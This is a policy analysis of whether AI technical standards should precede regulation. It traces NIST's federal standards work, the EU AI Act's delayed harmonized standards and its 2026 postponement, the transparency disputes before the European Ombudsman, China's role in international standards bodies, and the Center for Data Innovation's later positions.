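Wiley Rein's *NIST's Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019) called industry engagement "a centerpiece" of the federal effort. The firm linked standards to regulation more closely than NIST had. It wrote that standards on topics like safety and explainability could "form the foundation of regulatory approaches" by defining the outcome a regulator should seek, and it asked what "explainable" means for an algorithm that keeps learning. That is close to the letter's transparency example, though the firm did not mention the Center. It saw future regulation as a reason for companies to get involved early, and advised them to develop policy positions and present these to the agencies leading the international work.

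## Has the case for standards before oversight held up?

The European Union has provided the largest test of the letter's argument that standards should come before oversight. Its AI Act set legal duties first and left much of the technical detail to later standards. Those standards were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties, partly for that reason. But an existing international standard did not meet the Act's requirements, and other parts of the Act took effect without standards. In the United States, NIST did much of the groundwork Castro and New wanted, though explainability was still not ready for a standard in 2024.

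### Federal standards work after 2019

NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022, describes what became of the 2019 plan's recommendations. The government had a coordinator for AI standards, Elham Tabassi of NIST, and a working group had been bringing agencies together since April 2021. NIST was also working with the federal personnel office on a job category for AI, a step toward the career path the plan had recommended.

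Tabassi also sent agencies a questionnaire. Nearly all of them said AI mattered to their work. Nearly three years after Castro and New asked for a more active government role, there was a coordinator, but agencies' direct participation in AI standards was "minimal." Some thought it would be worth doing more but lacked the resources. NIST did not report whether the United States had lost influence as a result, so the questionnaire provides little evidence about whether Castro and New were right to worry.

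NIST started research on explainability, bias, security and the evaluation of AI systems, and held workshops to reach agreement on terms. Congress then told it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with common definitions of qualities such as transparency, safety and fairness. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is guidance rather than a technical standard, but shared definitions are the kind of groundwork the Center for Data Innovation said regulators needed.

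The next step was NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), which sorted topics by how ready they were:

- **Urgent and ready for standards:** terminology, methods for testing AI systems (including for bias), risk management, and transparency between developers and others about a system and its data.
- **Needed, but requiring more scientific work:** the energy use of AI models, and datasets for testing.
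- **Needed, but requiring "significant foundational work":** techniques for explaining and interpreting what AI systems do.

This ranking complicates the letter's transparency example. A standard for documenting a system was achievable and would help a court compare what vendors disclose, but a standard for explaining the system's decisions was much further off. Lawmakers who waited for that second standard before requiring explanations would still have had none five years later.

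NIST also had reason not to rush. It warned against premature standards in its 2019 plan, and in its 2024 plan it added that they might be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent." But the agency agreed with part of the letter's reasoning, observing that regulators in the United States and abroad were looking to standards for ways to put broad principles into practice.

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up standards-setting with what it calls "zero drafts." NIST writes a first text, revises it with public comments, and submits it to a private standards body as a proposal. The first two topics were testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. NIST (2025) released a detailed outline for the testing draft and asked for comments by 12 September, in time for the first public draft.

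The project gives the government more influence over a standard's starting point, while a private body still decides what to adopt. Castro and New asked for this sort of more active role. The work was still at an early stage six years after their letter, since NIST was consulting on the outline of a general framework for testing.

### The EU's late standards

The AI Act, published in July 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses and safety components of regulated products. The duties address problems such as bias, poor accuracy and lack of transparency, mostly in general terms.

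The detail is supposed to come from harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, so it was used to passing a law before the standards existed.

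European work on AI standards began before the AI Act passed. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee in June 2021, and the European Commission asked them for standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep up to date.

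The drafts had problems with their content as well as their timing. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all of the drafts a year earlier, in February 2025. The officials found fault with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

The European Commission then proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards "or other support tools," which was close to the letter's order of standards before oversight. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set fixed dates instead. Duties for the listed uses will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties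 were due to begin.

This gives Castro and New's case some support. EU lawmakers wrote that the lack of standards and guidance threatened to raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. They also wanted standards and guidance in place to reduce the risk that member states would interpret the duties differently, which is close to what the letter meant by "arbitrary" rules. But they also attributed the delay to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act, which finished standards would not have solved.

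The other reading is that the law caused the standards to be written. One piece of evidence is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organizations should manage AI. The Commission decided that companies could not use it to meet the Act's quality management requirement. The standard and the Act had different aims and different meanings of "risk". The one standard that CEN and CENELEC have published covers that requirement.

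In this case a standard did come first, but it did not fit the EU's law. A defender of the letter could reply that the EU should have written its law around the existing standard. That would have spared companies some work, but it would also have let a standards committee decide which risks the law covered.

Nobody can know whether the committee would have produced suitable standards without a law to work toward. Even with a law, it missed two deadlines, which suggests the task was hard whether the standards or the law came first. The law was also still changing when the work began, and the Commission had to replace its 2023 request with a new one in 2025.

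The EU's experience does support a more limited claim than the letter's. Companies need standards, or guidance that does the same job, well before broad technical duties start to apply, but not necessarily before a legislature passes the law. Castro and New did not separate passing a law from applying it. The distinction matters because a standards committee can use a law with a later start date to work out what its standards should cover.

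Some of the Act's rules took effect without standards. Its first bans have applied since February 2025. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. It pointed companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following standards would.

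The 2026 law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider whose system was not designed for this can still violate the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Lawmakers tied adequacy to the state of the art and to whether the safeguards demonstrably work, without waiting for a standard to define it.

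Like the American lending rule, the law specifies the result and leaves the method open. "Adequate" could still be hard to judge, and an agreed test would help. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well authorities can enforce it.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that timing was the main problem. She argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only gained time. If she is right, finished standards would clarify the duties without reducing them.

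### Questions of rights

A committee that decides how to measure bias, or how much explanation is enough, may be deciding a question about people's rights. CEN and CENELEC are private organizations, and the experts who write their standards are not elected. This legal objection applies whether standards come before or after oversight.

The objection has more force in the EU, where companies that follow harmonized standards are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. This presumption of conformity gives them a formal protection much like the liability shield that the Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers feared in 2019. The EU's Court of Justice has also treated harmonized standards as part of EU law, and ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to them.

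Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In a paper the group had commissioned, a lawyer argued that standard-setting must follow the EU's rule-of-law principles, including transparency and rights to participate. The group also said a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients.

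The Commission answered that it supervises the process closely. Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not write the standards. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law before it takes legal effect, and can refuse it. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterward. The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts.

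That last figure is hard to interpret because an independent expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation, and the Commission said it held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, called the transparency issues significant in an April 2026 letter to the European Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She cited the standards' legal status and "their potential impact on fundamental rights." Her decision that November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. She concluded that the standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission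 approves them, but urged it to press for more openness.

The Commission's review is the best answer to the objection, though only a partial one. It should catch a standard that protects people less than the law requires, but it is less useful where the law allows several approaches. Two tests for bias might both satisfy the Act and still favor different groups of people. The committee would choose between them, because the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements.

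This answer also depends on the law coming first. The Commission can reject a standard as too weak because legislators have already said what it must achieve. If the standard came first, as Castro and New preferred, the committee would choose what to measure with no legal requirement to check its choice against. A legislature could overrule the committee later, but by then companies might have built their products around what it chose.

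### China and international standards bodies

In the 2022 report to Congress, NIST announced a year-long study of China's role in international standards bodies over the previous decade. The study was to cover China's leadership posts on the committees that draft standards, the quality of its participation, and whether standards for some emerging technologies were being designed to favor Chinese interests. It would also consider what China's past conduct might indicate about its plans for AI.

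Almost three years after the letter's warning about China, the government was still preparing to collect evidence on China's influence. The study also had to recommend ways to "mitigate" that influence, a requirement that presupposed it was a problem.

The plan to look at the quality of participation was sensible, because a count of committee posts can mislead. A country can hold many posts and still lose the votes that matter to it, much as China lost the ISO vote on WAPI.

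The United States meanwhile championed the OECD's AI principles, helped found an international partnership on AI, and agreed to work on technical standards with the other G7 countries. This diplomacy was closer to what the letter called for than the agencies' record on standards committees, although agreeing on principles with allies is different from drafting standards.

By 2024 NIST was putting less emphasis on rivalry. Its global plan called for standards that people everywhere would see as neutral, and for help for countries at different stages of development to take part. It also quoted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the government to promote responsible AI principles with other nations, "including our competitors."

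ISO/IEC 42001 also bears on the letter's second argument. ANSI ran the secretariat of SC 42, the committee that produced the standard, but that could not make the standard acceptable under the AI Act, because the Commission decides which standards carry legal weight in the EU. China had tried to use WAPI to exclude foreign firms, which the EU was not doing. But in both cases a government's power over its own market mattered more than who ran the international committee, and a stronger American presence on committees would do little to change that.

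### The Center's later comments

The Center returned to explainability in October 2020, when NIST asked for comments on a draft paper about it. Castro and Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, signed the response. They still wanted precise terms and complained that NIST had confused explainability with accountability. They also wanted NIST to say whether an explanation has to make sense to each individual or only to a type of user, such as doctors.

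But the Center for Data Innovation (2020) later played down how much explanations matter for adoption. In its example, one system predicts rain correctly nine times out of ten but gives no reasons, while another is right seven times out of ten and lists the factors it used. The Center thought people might well trust the first more. It also cited a study in which 327 people judged systems for detecting offensive tweets. When a system was highly accurate, any explanation, true or false, reduced their trust in it.

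This seems to conflict with the letter, which had said that the lack of a transparency standard discourages adoption. The two positions are compatible if explanations matter mainly where the law requires them, as in the letter's example of judges. The Center didn't make that argument, though, and some of its evidence came from its own survey, in which only 19 percent of Americans said they would pay more for a smart toaster certified as "ethical by design." Shoppers' preferences are weak evidence of what defendants are owed, because defendants don't choose the software that scores them.

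In 2023 the White House science office asked which measures, "such as standards, regulations, investments," would protect people's rights and safety from AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2023) recommended a single national privacy law that would override state laws, rather than repeating the case for setting standards first. It opposed any requirement in that law for companies to limit the data they collect, saying such a requirement would have kept many current AI systems from training on existing datasets.

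When asked about oversight, the Center said that rules should apply to particular uses of AI, not to the technology itself. It pointed out that governments regulate nuclear weapons but not the field of nuclear physics. This position is consistent with the Center's 2018 opposition to blanket mandates for algorithms, and it allows different rules for lending, medicine and the courts.

The Center did not withdraw its 2019 argument in either response. But it wanted the White House to urge Congress to move quickly on the privacy law, and its answer did not make technical standards a condition for passing it. So by 2023 the Center was willing to support, without that condition, at least one kind of binding rule for companies that use AI.
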